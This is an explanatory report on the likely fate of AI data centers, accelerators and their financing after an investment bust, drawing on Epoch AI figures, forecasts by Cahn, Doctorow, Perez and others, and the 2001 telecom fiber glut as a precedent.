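# What Would Happen to AI Data Centers and Chips After an Investment Bust

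## What a bust would leave idle

An AI data center is a building full of accelerators, which are chips designed for AI computation, along with the network that connects them and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own, the TPU. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have built these centers fast enough to draw in lenders, landlords and private investors. An investment bust, meaning a sharp fall in the money available for building more, would leave those backers and any companies that failed with chips and buildings at every stage of completion. As of early December 2026 no general bust has happened, so most claims about its aftermath are forecasts.

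AI models could keep improving through a bust while the owners of the machines miss their loan payments. Andy Wu, a professor at Harvard Business School, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* that companies have borrowed against revenue they expect later and can go under if AI grows fast but not as fast as they had hoped.

### The parts of a data center and their lives

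The research group Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. (A gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 American homes.) Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the cost. The other $14 billion pays for land, the building, construction labor, and electrical and cooling equipment.

Power and cooling cost more than land and walls because the chips sit so close together. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarizes a breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein, which attributes close to a third of all spending to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators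 and turbines account for about 6 percent of the total, transformers 5, backup power supplies 4 and cooling 4.

On the computing side, Bernstein puts switches at about 3 percent of the total cost, and network cards, data-processing units and copper cabling at 2 to 3 percent each. Storage's share is very small. Subtracting these from Epoch AI's two-thirds for all computing hardware leaves about 55 percent for servers, whose main expense is the accelerators. This estimate is rough because Bernstein uses a lower total cost than Epoch AI, somewhere above $30 billion per gigawatt.

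| Part | Approximate share of cost | Usual life |
|---|---|---|
| Land | small | does not wear out |
| Grid connection and building | small | 12 to 15 years or more |
| Power and cooling equipment | 30% | 12 to 15 years |
| Network | 10% | 5 to 6 years |
| Servers, chiefly accelerators | 55% | 5 to 6 years, disputed |

The asset lives come from a second Epoch AI estimate, which models the yearly cost of owning a one-gigawatt center. It converts each purchase price into a yearly charge using a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the return investors require and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for the facility. If investors require 8 to 10 percent, those factors correspond to lives of about five and a half years for servers and network and 12 to 15 years for the facility. The facility figure is an average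 across parts with different lives; a concrete shell, for example, should outlast the pumps inside it.

In the model, the center's annual cost depends more on how long the servers last than on any other input. Shortening their life from seven years to three raises the cost from about $7 billion a year to about $13 billion. Nobody has settled which lifespan is more realistic. According to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years because newer chips overtake them and heavy use wears them out.

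Most of that yearly cost is money already spent. In Epoch AI's inputs, the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity, cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then comes to about $590 million a year, or about 7 percent of the $8.5 billion total in the model's central case. It is the largest part of a machine's avoidable cost, meaning what its owner saves by switching it off; space, staff and repairs make up most of the rest. A data center can therefore be a stranded asset, one that will never earn back its purchase price, and still be worth running. Machines left idle by a bust would often start running again once they were sold to a new owner.

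### Training and inference

A new owner's options would depend on whether the machines stay connected. AI companies use accelerators for training, which creates a model, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests.

Training needs a cluster, which is many accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. The chips process a large body of text or other data in batches and, after each batch, adjust billions of numbers inside the model. Thousands of accelerators share a batch. Each calculates corrections from its own portion, and they must combine the corrections before the next batch can start, so that every copy of the model stays the same. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so chips must also exchange partial results while processing a batch. These exchanges happen many thousands of times in a run, and one slow link delays all the chips. Inference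 depends less on the network, because a request uses only the chips that hold one copy of the model, often a single server or rack, and they don't need to exchange data with chips that hold other copies.

The size of a single site also matters because, according to Epoch AI, larger sites make more capable models easier to train. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A creditor who broke up a cluster and sold the servers separately would mostly be selling inference capacity. The network accounts for perhaps a tenth of the cluster's cost, but the largest training runs are impossible without it.

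Both kinds of work use a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

### Who owns the capacity, and who paid for it

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. The count covers chips that have been delivered, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that installing them can take more time, so some are not running yet.

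Epoch AI's *AI chips* found in November 2026 that the total capacity of AI chips had risen 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. Google alone holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

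The companies best known for AI own much less computing capacity than they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of that capacity. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), they used around 6 million. Other users probably accounted for most of the world's AI computing capacity, as Josh You (2026) argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Unlike the other independent developers, SpaceXAI owns its data centers, and it now rents out part of them. Epoch AI lists it as the owner of Colossus 1, a large cluster that opened in 2024, and Anthropic as the user.

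Two other kinds of owner, neoclouds and data center landlords, matter more in a bust than their size suggests. Neoclouds, such as the well-known CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs and often have heavy debts. Their customers include startups and giants such as Microsoft, which rents neocloud capacity and then rents it out to its own customers. Data center landlords own the land, the building and the power connection, and lease the space to a tenant who brings the servers. One failure could therefore involve a landlord, a chip owner, a company renting the chips and that company's customers, with a separate contract at each step.

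The company whose name is on a data center may not be its sole owner, either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors hold part of some clusters through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to own the assets and owe the debt on them). Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will be one such cluster. Other clusters belong wholly to a technology company but serve as collateral for its loans.

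The hyperscalers paid for most of their early building out of profits, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year (*AI data centers*). They have filled the gap with bonds and joint ventures. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Neoclouds borrow against customers' promises. Wu points out that OpenAI had promised $100 billion contracts to several suppliers while its revenue fell far short of covering them, and that the suppliers had used those contracts to raise money. Suppliers also finance their customers. In 2025 Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips.

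Wu expects a bust to hurt AI developers and neoclouds most. He expects the largest technology companies to earn lower profits but avoid real distress, because they have plenty of customers outside AI. If he is right, these companies, which own 71 percent of the world's accelerators, would not be forced to sell them, and the forced sales would come from the owners of the other 29 percent.

The spending commitments make that slightly less reassuring. By late October 2026 the five hyperscalers had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for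 other orders. A 30-year lease would outlast five generations of servers. The companies report these figures differently, however, and some of the money is unrelated to data centers. Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than they bring in, and Oracle does not expect its cash flow to turn positive again until 2028.

### Four kinds of idle capacity

Rents per GPU-hour, the usual measure of what computing capacity is worth, fell in late November 2026. SpaceX cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded a rise for one Blackwell model in the last week of the month. The hyperscalers kept their large commitments.

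A bust would go further, and it would leave different owners with different idle assets. A running cluster that has lost its customers would be the easiest to put back into use, because everything in it works and a new tenant could start within days if the price were right. There are already small cases of this. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Those startups still owe the rent, so they bear the loss first, and the cluster's owner loses money only if they fail.

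The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes makers and traders stuck with unsold servers in late 2026. Epoch AI's totals exclude chipmakers' unsold inventory, so in a bust these servers would come on top of the chips already sold. They are easy to ship anywhere with enough power, but they earn nothing while they sit unsold, and newer models keep arriving. Idle servers don't always mean weak demand, though. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon has allegedly been taking delivery of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month for its own use, at sites that lack electricity.

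An empty finished building has power and cooling but no servers. Its owner is often a landlord, so the outcome depends on the tenant. Slightly less than half of Meta's $800 billion in commitments is for data center leases that have not started yet, and Meta would still owe rent on those halls if it changed its plans and left them empty. A startup in the same position might stop paying. The building loses value far more slowly than chips do, and it could later house newer chips or less demanding work. However, an ordinary tenant has little use for a hall fitted out for 100-kilowatt racks.

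Half-built sites are the hardest to value. The largest data centers go from bare land to operation in under two years, but they open in phases. Epoch AI forecast that one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites would open its first phase in March 2026 and be finished in September 2027, and that Hyperion would not open its first phase until January 2028. If funding stopped between phases, one campus could contain a working cluster, an empty hall and bare foundations. Some of the unfinished work would be off-site, on the power grid. Utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the grid between 2025 and 2030, much of it to serve data centers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that if many centers shut, the local lines and substations would probably be mostly unnecessary, while long-distance transmission lines would remain useful to someone.

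## Four forecasts of where the capacity would go and what it would do

Forecasts differ on what would happen to idle machines after an AI bust. Some people expect cheap computing to reach startups, universities and public bodies. Others expect a few rich companies to acquire it. Skeptics think most of it would be worth little. Some writers on AI risk focus less on who would own the hardware than on how it would affect AI itself. They warn that cheap leftover hardware could speed up later progress or let people build dangerous systems undetected. Most of these arguments date from 2025 or earlier, when the industry relied less on debt than it does now.

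### Cheap computing for many users

In September 2023, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote in *AI's $200B Question* that companies were building too much GPU capacity, and that this was good in the long term even if things got messy first. He gave his reasons in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He took Nvidia's yearly revenue, doubled it to cover the rest of the data centers, and doubled it again so that businesses buying the computing could earn a margin. Customers would have to spend about $600 billion a year on AI to justify that rate of building, and even on generous assumptions he estimated that their spending would fall $500 billion short. The industry has long outgrown those figures, but his forecast doesn't depend on them.

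An hour on one company's H100 is much like an hour on another's, so customers choose the cheapest. The owner of a railway between two cities can charge a good price because there is only room for so many tracks, but GPU owners have no such protection, and in 2024 new ones kept entering the business. Once a company has bought its machines, any rent above the cost it could avoid by switching them off is better than none. Rivals therefore undercut one another until the price is close to that cost, as Cahn says airlines almost always do. Electricity is such a small part of a data center's yearly cost that rents could fall very far before an owner saved money by switching off. Cahn concludes that investors would bear most of the harm, while founders would carry on with cheaper computing and what they had learned during the boom.

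This forecast depends on enough owners surviving the bust to compete with one another, and on startups being able to pay the rent. Startups might struggle to pay, because a bust that cut the price of computing would also cut the venture capital they use to buy it. Cahn also expects better chips to erode the value of old ones quickly, so the bargain would not last long. But a startup can rent a few GPUs for a week, so people who could never bid for a data center could still use cheap computing.

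Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, expects people to salvage what is left after a bust. His blog post, Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), lists the useful remains as cheap GPUs from bankruptcy sales, skilled people looking for work, and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. In a December 2025 lecture, Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he predicted that owners would close most of the data centers or sell them for parts, and that visual-effects artists and climate scientists would get the GPUs for pennies on the dollar. According to Salon (2026), his June 2026 book also argues for popping the bubble and salvaging what remains.

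Doctorow himself weakens the hardware half of this forecast. He says that AI companies' GPUs burn out in two or three years. If so, a climate scientist who bought one at auction could not use it for long. The software half is stronger. He runs several models on a laptop that has no GPU, and he thinks American developers never tried very hard to make their models efficient, because heavy use of computing impressed investors. Chinese developers, whom US export controls cut off from the best chips, had to get more out of weaker ones. He expects everyone to work that way after a crash. AI would then spread widely, but the data centers would contribute little to that spread.

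Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, makes a more modest claim in *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. She says the data centers "certainly will be worth something to someone in the longer term," whether or not they pay off as their investors intend. This is plausible, but it doesn't specify who would find them valuable.

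The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute, would like the capacity to go to the public. It expects tenants to stop paying their leases in a bust and the data center companies to become insolvent. Governments could then buy the sites and their computing power at a discount and use them to build a public AI model. The institute takes this goal from Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who want Canadian universities and public agencies to build and run models for practical use. Switzerland has already started building a large language model with its own public computing power.

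The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* summarizes similar American proposals from the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali, who wants government programs that give the public access to AI technology. He also wants Congress to separate the business of developing AI software from the business of owning data centers. Under such a law, an AI developer presumably couldn't buy a failed neocloud.

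A government could buy computing for the public even if the market had stopped working. It would have to find the money during a downturn, and quickly, because the chips lose value every year. It would also have to keep paying for electricity, so a small site, or part of a large one, would suit most public buyers better.

### A few rich firms

Transformer's article ends with a different kind of buyer, an AI company or investor with enough money and conviction to wait out the crash. Such a buyer could get computing capacity for cents on the dollar and might speed up its own research. It wouldn't need to expect an ordinary return. Someone who believes that AI will transform the economy within five or ten years has a reason to buy while other investors are leaving.

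The article argues that such buyers would exist because the largest investors in AI can afford big losses. In it, Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, recalls that the major technology companies spent years holding cash they would not spend. That premise is weaker now that Alphabet and Meta spend more cash than they bring in. They could probably still borrow when a neocloud couldn't, and that may be enough for the argument to hold.

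In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that resale prices will disappoint, partly because a buyer also needs somewhere to run the machines. A used H100 needs power, cooling, a network and people who know how to operate it. Most businesses that use AI have none of these and rent from hyperscalers instead. In a glut, the organizations that do have them are largely the ones that already have too much capacity to rent out, so he concludes that the potential sellers and buyers are mostly the same companies.

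His point applies best to chips that a creditor removes and sells separately. A cluster sold with its building comes with power and cooling, and perhaps its staff. But even at ten cents on the dollar, a one-gigawatt center would cost about $4.4 billion, which a hyperscaler can raise but a university can't unless the seller divides the site.

A rich company may be able to lease capacity instead of buying it. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel's early 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella said that the industry would overbuild. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because all the building could only lower prices. Under such a lease, the landlord and the lender take the loss, while the tenant decides how to use the machines.

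If rich firms absorbed the capacity, they might also end the price war that Cahn relies on. He contrasts GPU rental, which newcomers could still enter in 2024, with ordinary cloud computing, where a few large sellers dominate. A bust would hit the newcomers hardest. If it bankrupted most neoclouds and the hyperscalers took over their clusters, a few large sellers could come to dominate GPU rental too, and they could keep rents up or use the machines themselves. Nadella doubts that any one company could take the whole market, because corporate customers insist on having several suppliers. That gives customers some protection against a monopoly but less against high prices, since the existing cloud companies earn excellent margins, as Patel told him.

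The people who know how to use the machines might end up in the same places. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) started a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, where one commenter thought companies wanting an AI team would buy the developers that failed, and that OpenAI, for instance, might become part of Microsoft. Another pointed out that Google has plenty of its own money, while OpenAI and Anthropic would need rich backers to rescue them. Mergers like these would put hardware, staff and models under fewer owners.

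### Machines that nobody much wants

Greenstein doubts that a bust would leave much for others to use. He argues in Transformer's article that AI data centers are so specialized that they would work poorly for any other purpose. Their builders expect some of them to last only three to five years. GPUs are very good at arithmetic but poor at most of what businesses want from a data center, such as storage and backup. Builders have also put many of the sites where land and energy are cheap, which can be far from users.

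People often find new uses for old industrial buildings. Greenstein cites a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories and now houses a data center. But he finds it much harder to think of a second use for the data centers in the middle of Louisiana, the state where Meta is building Hyperion. Another expert in the article suggests cryptocurrency mining, at cents on the dollar.

One obvious second use is inference, and a reader's comment under the article disputes the importance of distance for it. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, and less than 100 to the East Coast and back. At the time, ChatGPT took around 530 milliseconds to start answering, so sending the question to Louisiana would have lengthened the wait by about a tenth. The commenter makes an exception for live speech and translation. The delay hardly matters for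 a task that takes a model minutes or hours.

Nadella told Patel that the speed of light prevents Microsoft from serving the whole world from one data center in Texas. That is a good reason to have sites on several continents, but a site in Texas or Louisiana can still be useful to Americans.

Greenstein's argument about the other equipment is stronger. Answering a request takes storage and ordinary processors as well as the model, and a site built purely for training may have too few of both. Nadella also wants this equipment close to his accelerators, partly because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, run other programs as they go. A buyer could install the missing machines and would subtract their cost from the bid. That lowers the value of a remote training site, but not to zero if enough people still want to use AI.

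There is at least one precedent for a data center that nobody wanted. Ericsson abandoned a $1.3 billion site in Vaudreuil-Dorion, Quebec, ten months after building it in 2016. In 2020 it was still mostly vacant, with a small security and maintenance crew keeping it from falling into ruin, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Vaudreuil-Dorion is just outside Montreal, so remoteness can't have been the main problem. This is only one case, from before the AI boom.

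Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London, raises a different objection. Optimists about bubbles often cite her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, which describes five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century. In each, speculators overbuild, a crash follows, and society then gets the wider benefit in what she calls a golden age. She treats AI as an extension of the fifth revolution, in information technology, which began in the 1970s. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

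Perez's theory doesn't support the hopeful forecast for AI data centers, because in her theory the value of overbuilding depends on what speculators build. It proves worthwhile when they build networks that give producers access to far larger markets, as canals, railways, the telegraph and electricity did. Such a network earns little until it is complete, since a farmer can't ship crops to port on a railway that stops halfway there. It takes a bubble to raise the money to finish one before any part of it makes a profit. Perez says in Transformer's article that AI data centers don't belong on this list. They are production capacity, like very expensive steel or hydroelectric plants, and their owners sell the product over the internet, which already exists.

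If Perez is right, the comparison with railways and with the optical fiber left over from the dot-com boom is much weaker, because completing the planned data centers would not open a new market as completing a railway did. The leftovers could still be useful. A hydroelectric plant can supply people with cheap power for decades after its builder goes bankrupt. Whether or not a data center counts as infrastructure, it is a worse thing to inherit, mainly because its chips, which are its most expensive part, age so quickly.

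In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery applies Perez's theory to the separate parts of the boom. He agrees that chips are a disappointing legacy, since they break down and better ones replace them. He has more hope for chip factories and the power supply. He quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said the company had been short of space and power to run its chips, and that such assets last 15 to 20 years. If bankruptcies wiped out the cost of building new power plants, Thompson argues, whoever came next would get very cheap electricity. Perez also includes electricity in her list of infrastructures.

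Hood was speaking during a boom, when every site with a power connection had a customer. A bust would show whether the power was valuable in itself or only because there were chips that needed it. Thompson's division of the assets still seems right, though. A lender with a claim on used GPUs could recover a very different amount from one with a claim on a power connection, even in the same bankruptcy.

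### Faster or less visible AI progress

On LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov observed that AI companies can cut their spending on training and research at short notice. Data centers built to serve users cost much more, and recovering that cost takes years of use. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt the cloud companies. It would also make computing cheap, so the AI companies might neither gain nor lose much overall.

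Remmelt had written the original post to urge critics of the AI companies to prepare for a crash, which would weaken the companies and give their opponents an opening. Nesov's point complicated that, because Remmelt reckoned that computing accounted for over half of the costs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and cheaper computing would help them hold out until investors came back. Remmelt was also worried about the research. Computing would stay cheap for as long as the GPUs lasted, which was at least three years. By then many researchers would have decided that there was no future in enlarging transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. With nobody pressing them to release products, they would follow their curiosity and look for new designs, which might need less computing and data. Remmelt noticed the resemblance to Cahn's argument and quoted it, though Cahn welcomes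 nearly the same event that worries Remmelt.

The weak point is the researchers' pay, because a company that has just lost its funding may not let its staff experiment, however cheap the GPUs are. Another commenter described the opposite sequence, in which models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, companies concentrate on cutting costs, and models improve even less. Remmelt's case depends less than it seems to on the assumption that transformers have reached a dead end. If debt brought AI companies down while their models were still improving, as Wu thinks possible, researchers would have cheap computing and a method that still worked.

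An older argument is that cheaper hardware would make advanced AI more dangerous by letting more organizations build it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) considers superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He supposes that only companies or nations with very large budgets could afford to build it at first, but that more organizations could as hardware became cheaper. He expects a race with more competitors to be harder to restrain, and agreements among them to be harder to reach. A team on a low budget may have no money for safety staff, and small labs are harder than large ones for inspectors, regulators and outside researchers to see. In the worst case he describes, hardware is so cheap and powerful that anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

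McAleese calls an abundance of cheap, powerful computing of this kind a hardware overhang. One remedy he considers is for large, well-funded labs to buy so much hardware that one of them reaches superintelligence first. But he points out that this might speed everything up and leave less time for safety research, so it could easily do more harm than good. He thinks it might be better to slow down hardware improvement. He also mentions a more practical measure, which is for cloud companies to refuse to rent large amounts of computing to customers they have reason to distrust.

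McAleese was writing about chips that get steadily better and cheaper. A bust would instead make existing chips cheaper, and factories would probably make fewer new ones. A small team would gain only if someone sold or rented it a working cluster, so his worry applies mostly if the capacity spreads. If rich firms absorbed it, there might be fewer organizations at the frontier than before, and regulators would find them more easily. But a firm that had bought its computing for cents on the dollar could also move faster.

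Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, expects a crash to slow AI modestly by reducing investment capital. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) wrote that a 50 percent fall in AI stocks might push back his forecast of transformative AI by a couple of years. A reader of the post went further, arguing that AI has advanced through exponential improvements in computing and algorithms, which required exponential growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field. A bust would interrupt that growth. Todd agreed that if investment in computing fell a lot and stayed down, AI capabilities would advance much more slowly for as long as that lasted.

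A long bust would hold back the leading developers even if leftover capacity were cheap, while some smaller groups gained on them. Two more years of growth at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year would multiply the world's AI computing capacity by about 6.8. If building stopped instead, a developer that used 10 percent of the existing capacity would need 68 percent of it to have as much computing as it could have expected from two years of normal growth. At most one developer could get that much, and probably none would. A group with a thousandth of the capacity would need less than one percent, which it might well be able to buy in a fire sale.

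Todd had two reservations about the stronger argument. The first was that stock prices can crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers have steady income from other businesses. He later found this less plausible, since by then debt was funding more of the computing and the hyperscalers were spending a larger share of their revenue on it. The second, which has held up better, was that past investment has already paid for a lot of growth that hasn't happened yet. A cut in spending might therefore take a couple of years to show, and by then further advances might have brought investors back. After hearing this, the reader no longer expected a long downward spiral. The hyperscalers' $3 trillion of commitments makes the delay more likely, as long as they honor them.

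### What can be true together

Several of these forecasts can be true at once. A hyperscaler could buy a bankrupt neocloud's cluster and rent it out by the hour to startups and universities, which would concentrate ownership but spread use more widely. The hopeful forecast would then fail only if the new owner kept the machines for its own work or had so few competitors that it didn't need to lower the price.

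A collapse in value can also be good for users. The same fall in price can leave a lender with a tenth of its loan and later let a startup rent the GPUs for little more than the cost of running them. Users stop benefiting only when the rent drops below the avoidable cost, because the owner then switches the machines off. Doctorow and Cahn disagree about whether this will happen. Doctorow thinks most data centers will close because running them won't pay, while Cahn's reasoning implies that the price will fall until it does, at least for whoever bought them cheaply.

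Todd's and Remmelt's forecasts could both be right at different times. AI progress might slow for two or three years and then speed up, if researchers had used that time to find better methods and the old clusters still worked when investment returned. McAleese's fears are harder to reconcile with a few large companies absorbing nearly all the capacity. The worst combination for oversight might be well-known companies owning most of the capacity while a few large clusters are sold cheaply to little-known buyers.

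What divides the forecasters is mostly a matter of fact:

- How long does an old accelerator earn more than its avoidable cost? If the answer is two or three years, a slow government or a long bust would miss most of the benefit.
- Do creditors keep clusters whole? A whole cluster can train large models but costs more than most buyers can pay. Loose servers suit Doctorow's climate scientists.
- How many companies would still be competing to rent out GPUs, and would enough people want inference to fill sites that were built for training?
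- What could a secondhand cluster train, and would anyone outside know who was using it?
- Would investment return while the hardware was still worth running?

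## What became of surplus fiber and hosting centers after 2001

People who expect an AI bust to leave something useful behind often point to the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002. Phone and internet companies had spent about $90 billion in five years laying nearly 40 million miles of optical fiber, the thin glass strands that carry data as light, in the United States (Fordahl 2002, Associated Press). Most of the long-distance carriers then went bankrupt, and buyers picked up their cables for a few cents on the dollar. The precedent is useful because researchers can trace the same cables for more than a decade after the crash.

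### How the glut arose

The builders believed that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom. Two US government agencies repeated it without any other source. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom replied that the number had always referred to capacity and that it had not meant to mislead anyone.

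Internet traffic could not have doubled every three months for long, as Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Internet growth*. Traffic doubling at that rate grows sixteenfold in a year. At the end of 1994 the main US internet lines carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of sixteenfold growth would have multiplied that by almost 17 million, enough to give each of 500 million users 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day. Odlyzko concluded that traffic had grown that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year since.

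Doubling every year is still very fast, but the carriers failed because they had borrowed to build for much faster growth. Wu sees the same danger for AI companies.

Estimates of how much fiber lay idle in 2002 vary widely because analysts counted different things. Dreazen, citing the research firm TeleGeography, reported that only 2.7 percent of installed US fiber was in use. TeleGeography also estimated that about 10 percent of fibers carried any traffic, and that carriers had lit only 10 percent of the channels on those fibers, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). (A channel is one color of light, and a single fiber can carry dozens.) Together, these estimates put usage at about 1 percent of potential capacity, which is what the cables could have carried with equipment on every strand and channel. The 2.7 percent is probably also a share of potential capacity,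 since other estimates of the share of strands in use were much higher. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade group, cited estimates that carriers had lit 25 percent of the fiber in long-distance networks and 45 to 75 percent within cities, according to Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002).

The investment bank Merrill Lynch found that in 2002 traffic filled an average of 10.7 percent of the capacity carriers had already equipped, which excludes dark fiber. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports that the historical average was only 15 percent, because carriers build for the busiest moments and keep some lines as backups. A fiber manufacturer used the 10.7 percent figure to argue that there was no glut. It said that if peak traffic was ten times the average, the networks would need 107 percent of their capacity at peak times and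 would run short by winter. The TIA's president warned that some people would pick up the phone and hear no dial tone.

The expected fiber shortage never came. In May 2005, about 85 percent of US fiber was still dark and less than 5 percent of total capacity was in use, about the same as in 2001, according to *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005). The amount of idle fiber depends on whether one counts unlit fiber or unused capacity, and estimates of idle AI capacity after a bust would also depend on the definition used.

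### What the buyers paid

| Network | Cost to build | Sale price | Buyer | Year completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360networks' Atlantic cable | about $770 million | $17–18 million | Columbia Ventures | 2003 |
| Global Crossing | $4–15 billion, disputed | $250 million for 61.5% | ST Telemedia, Singapore | 2003 |
| FLAG Telecom | $3.3 billion (book value of assets) | $211 million | Reliance, India | 2004 |
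| Tyco Global Network | about $3 billion | $130 million | VSNL, India | 2005 |
| Global Crossing, second sale | – | $3 billion, including debt | Level 3, United States | 2011 |

The sale prices are more certain than the costs. For Global Crossing, CBS News' *Global Crossing's Road To Ruin* puts spending on the network at nearly $15 billion, while Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* puts it at nearly $4 billion, based on securities filings. The Tyco figure is a TeleGeography analyst's estimate, which Le Maistre reported in *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*. FLAG's $3.3 billion is the value the company gave for its assets in its bankruptcy filing, which The Royal Gazette covered. Rediff's *Reliance buys Flag for Rs 950 crore* (2004) gives FLAG's final sale price.

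The 360networks cable is the clearest case because a court sold a single cable soon after its completion. The company finished it in March 2001, $80 million under a budget of $850 million, according to Computerworld's *360Networks lights up trans-Atlantic fiber cable* (2001). Three months later, the company filed for bankruptcy. Columbia Ventures, an investment firm, bought the cable for $18 million according to Network Computing's *CNT Goes Cheap-Sea Diving* (2003), or $17 million according to The Irish Times' *360 Networks agrees to sell US-Ireland cable for $17m*. Either way, it paid a little over two cents on the dollar for a nearly new cable. VSNL paid about four cents on the dollar for Tyco's network. Both prices are lower than the ten cents on the dollar that some people imagine for AI data centers.

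Global Crossing's creditors also lost money by waiting. When the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia offered $750 million for 79 percent of it, according to the Taipei Times (2002). The creditors refused, hoping for more at auction. In August they accepted $250 million from the same two buyers for 61.5 percent. The first offer valued all the shares at about $950 million and the second at about $410 million.

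CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million* reports that Global Crossing's creditors were to receive $300 million in cash, $200 million in notes and 38.5 percent of the new company. At the price the buyers paid, that share was worth about $157 million. The package came to roughly $660 million against debts of $12.4 billion, or about five cents on the dollar. Shareholders got nothing, but the banks did better than the average creditor. In spring 2003 a dealer expected their loans to pay out at roughly 23 cents on the dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out*.

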